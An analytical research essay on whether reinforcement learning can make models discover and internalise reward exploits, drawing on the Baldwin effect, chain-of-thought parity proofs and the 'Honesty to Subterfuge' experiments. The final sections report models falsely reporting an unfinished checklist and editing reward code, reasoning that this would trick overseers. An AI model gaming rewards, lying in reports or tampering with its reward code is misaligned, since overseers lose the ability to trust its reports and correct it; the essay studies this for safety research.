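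### How learning can guide evolution

Biologists call a similar process the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. Offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, but learning can still change which genes natural selection favours. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated this with an extreme example.

Their simulated organisms had a small neural network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. The network was useful only if all 20 connections were right, and getting 19 right was no better than getting none right. Each connection had two settings, so there were 2²⁰ combinations, and a random one had about a one in a million chance of working.

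Each gene could be correct, wrong or open. If a gene was open, a switch determined its connection, and the organism set that switch at random on every trial. If the organism found the right combination, it recognised this and stopped. It could never find the combination if even one gene was wrong.

Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, gives the settings. The population had 1,000 organisms, and each could make up to 1,000 trials in its lifetime. At the start, half of the genes were open, a quarter were correct and a quarter were wrong. An organism's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its fitness:

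> fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − trials needed / 1,000)

An organism that never found the combination had a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 correct genes had a fitness of 20.

Without learning, the fitness landscape is flat except for a single point. With learning, an organism that has no wrong genes and *Q* open ones succeeds on each trial with a probability of 1/2^*Q*. Averaging the formula over many lifetimes gives these values:

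| Open genes (the rest correct) | Average trials needed | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 19.9 |
| 0 | none | 20 |

The isolated peak now has a slope around it. Replacing an open gene with a correct one doubles the chance of success on each trial, so selection can favour the change long before all 20 genes are correct.

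The population still needs some luck to reach the slope. Only about 3 of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes. Belew estimated that about two organisms in the first generation would find the combination, assuming each had ten open genes. But organisms without wrong genes have about 13 open ones on average, which lowers the estimate to about 0.6. A population may therefore take a few generations to produce its first success.

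After that, selection worked quickly. In Houghton's summary (*Cooperation as well as learning*, 2024), wrong genes disappeared within about 20 generations, leaving roughly 55% of the genes correct and 45% open. Hinton and Nowlan never saw evolution solve the problem without learning.

### Does the learned solution become innate?

The open genes persisted because an organism with only a few of them learns the correct settings for those genes almost immediately. As the table shows, having two open genes instead of none reduces average fitness by less than half a percent.

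In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue that the original simulation therefore showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. Showing the Baldwin effect required the learned solution to become innate. They ran the simulation until every organism had the same genes. All 20 genes ended up correct in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimate that without learning this would happen in about 9 in 100 million runs.

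So in most runs, the solution never became fully innate. Giving organisms more chances to learn could even make it less likely to become innate. Fontanari and Santos found that the best number of trials for 20 genes was around 250. With many more trials, organisms that had to learn the solution did almost as well as those born with it.

The same could happen to a model that reliably finds an exploit by reasoning. Once nearly every rollout succeeds, using the exploit without reasoning first earns hardly any extra reward, unless training penalises long answers.

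### How far the comparison with RL goes

In both cases, search can complete a partial solution that could not earn the reward on its own. A model's weights may favour only some of the choices an exploit needs, and the model may find the others by trial and error during the task. Training can then reward the partial tendency, much as selection rewarded organisms with some correct genes and some open ones. But run-time search helps only with choices that the model varies. A required choice that it almost always gets wrong acts like a wrong gene.

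Blind trial and error doesn't reduce the number of guesses needed. The 1,000 organisms could make a million trials in each generation, about as many as there were combinations. Learning helped because it required far fewer organisms, and Hinton and Nowlan point out that a learning trial takes far fewer resources than producing an organism. Likewise, a thousand blind guesses in one rollout use less compute than a thousand rollouts, but are no more likely to include the right answer. A reasoning model does better when source code or error messages let it rule out many guesses at once. Hinton and Nowlan expected that a better learning method would make their effect stronger.

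The organisms also had to recognise the right combination. In RL, the reward usually arrives after the rollout ends, so the model can settle on an exploit only if it has other evidence that the exploit will work, such as the result of a test it can run itself.

The comparison doesn't hold for inheritance. An organism that discovers the right switch settings still passes on genes that leave those switches open, so its offspring have to discover the settings again. The policy gradient, by contrast, acts directly on the text that contains the discovery. This is closer to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquire.

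Hinton and Nowlan explain why Lamarckian inheritance would be difficult even if biology allowed it. It would require working out which genetic changes produce a given learned trait through the complicated processes of growth and learning. For a neural network, computing the gradient solves a local version of this problem by giving the direction in which to change every weight to make the successful text more likely. RL should therefore be able to absorb a discovery much faster than evolution could through the Baldwin effect.

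Mating, which has no counterpart in training, also slowed evolution. An organism with all 20 correct genes would usually fail to pass on the full combination unless its mate was nearly identical.

### Parity with the steps written out

Learning theory offers another reason to think that reasoning helps. In the parity problem, a network must determine whether the number of 1s in some secret positions is odd or even. Gradient descent has almost no slope to follow when the network has to answer directly, but the network can learn the task when training also teaches it the intermediate results.

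Suppose each bit is +1 or −1 and the secret positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8, so the parity is the product of those four bits. The network can write the product of bits 2 and 3, then the product of bits 5 and 8, then the product of those two results. Each step depends on only two earlier values.

For 64 bits with 32 secret positions, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible secrets. But each step only has to pick a pair from at most 94 earlier values, which gives at most 4,371 pairs. Training also compares each step's result with the correct one, so the right pair gets credit immediately.

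Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that when a simple network is trained on the intermediate results, the number of updates it needs to learn parity grows only polynomially with the number of bits. With only the final answer, gradient descent on averaged gradients needs exponentially many updates. They also trained a network the size of BERT on 32-bit parity, which it learned easily with the intermediate results but had not learned after more than two million updates without them.

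The theorem extends to any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, as long as training gives the correct result of every step. That includes functions protected by cryptography, which no efficient method can learn from final answers alone. The intermediate results make these functions learnable by showing how the secret key affects each stage of the calculation.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves similar results for a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models. If training supplies the correct earlier results at every step, one update is enough. The slope towards the right pair then shrinks only with the square of the number of bits. If the network must build on its own results, it learns one level of the calculation per update, so 32 secret positions take five updates.

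These proofs rely on carefully chosen step sizes and on a network with a built-in way to turn the sum of two bits into their product. The experiments used smaller steps and many more updates. They compared four ways of training the network on 64-bit inputs, with these results for 32 secret positions:

| What training scores | What each step builds on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | The network's own earlier results | No better than guessing |
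| Every step | The network's own earlier results | Steps improve, but the final answer does not |
| Every step | Its own results, with later steps switched off until earlier ones work | Learns parity |
| Every step | Correct earlier results | Learns parity |

The first row is the most relevant to exploits. This network had as much room to write intermediate results as the others, but training never specified what they should be. It learned nothing, so room to reason did not by itself create a gradually improving path. However, Kim and Suzuki trained the network by ordinary gradient descent, whereas RL can also reinforce a correct chain of steps that the model happens to sample. With this many steps, though, an untrained model would almost never sample one.

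*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) measures a task's "globality", which is roughly how many parts of the input a model must consider together before it learns anything about the answer. Transformers trained from scratch struggle to learn tasks with high globality, and giving them space for notes without guidance on what to write does not remove this difficulty. Training them on the correct notes can help, but they may then do badly on inputs unlike those in training.

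### Who teaches the middle steps of an exploit?

The positive results on parity all assume that someone knows the correct intermediate results. Nobody provides these for an exploit, because a developer who knew them would normally fix the flaw instead.

A language model may still have learned the steps from pretraining or honest debugging. The parity results therefore support the idea that RL can find exploits by combining familiar reasoning steps. They offer much less support if one of the steps is unlike anything the model has learned and only the finished exploit earns a reward.

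### Training on exploits found by reflection

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested whether exploits that a model finds at run time can change its later behaviour. They adapted the increasingly serious tasks from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. Denison and colleagues, who designed those tasks, had speculated that the more serious exploits "may be too complex to be discovered via exploration".

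In one task, a model had to report whether someone had completed a checklist before an expensive experiment. Some items were unfinished, but only a false report earned a high reward. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, never gave a false report in 10,240 single attempts. When the researchers then showed the model its reward after each attempt and asked it to reflect on how to do better before trying again, it found the exploit in 2% of 512 rollouts. More capable models found it more often, up to 97% of the time.

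Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the 2%. A behaviour that never appears in 10,240 attempts probably occurs in fewer than 3 in 10,000, so ten independent attempts would produce it less than 0.3% of the time. But the request to reflect also directed the model's attention to its reward, which may have increased its tendency to lie as well as its ability to find the exploit.

McKee-Reid and colleagues next trained GPT-4o-mini on four tasks in sequence. For each task, they collected the model's attempts that scored above a threshold and trained it to imitate them. One version collected only single attempts, while the other allowed up to five attempts with reflection and kept the one that succeeded. Both versions could generate the same number of tokens. They then tested the trained models without reflection, so an exploit had to appear on the first attempt.

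The last task offered a chance to edit the reward code, and the researchers never trained on it. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Condition | Edits to the reward code |
|---|---|
| Before training, single attempts | None in 10,240 |
| Before training, with reflection | None |
| After training on successful single attempts | None |
| After training on successes found with reflection | Very rare, in two of three runs |

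Each test after training used 1,024 attempts, so even one edit is a rate of about 0.1%, which is common enough for RL to find.

The model had not found this exploit through reflection, so training could not simply have copied it into the weights. Training on the milder exploits apparently made the model more inclined to game the reward in general. In one transcript, the model reads the reward function and reasons that changing it will trick its overseers into giving a higher score.

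Still, the experiment is weak evidence that reflection caused the difference. Two of the three runs without reflection stopped after the second task because the model had produced fewer than ten successes on the third. One run with reflection stopped for the same reason. That leaves two runs with reflection and one without to compare after all four tasks. The run without reflection had trained on more false checklist reports in the fourth task (342, against 78 and 144), yet it never edited the reward code.

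The method also differs from the policy gradient in a way that favours memorisation. McKee-Reid and colleagues selected only the successful attempt from each series, so the model was trained to produce immediately what it had first found after several tries. Ordinary RL on a long rollout would also reinforce the failed tries and the reflection that led to the success. Because honest work could not earn a high reward in these tasks, every training example contained an exploit. In most real training, honest solutions would compete with the exploits.

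To find out what RL puts into the weights, researchers could take a model that has learned an exploit by reasoning and make it answer without reasoning. If it still uses the exploit, the weights now produce the exploit directly. If its rate of using the exploit falls back to where it was before training, RL has mainly strengthened the reasoning that leads to the exploit. Researchers could then replace the flaw it exploits with a new one of similar difficulty and let the model reason again. If it finds the new flaw more often than it would have before training, it has learned something about searching for exploits in general.
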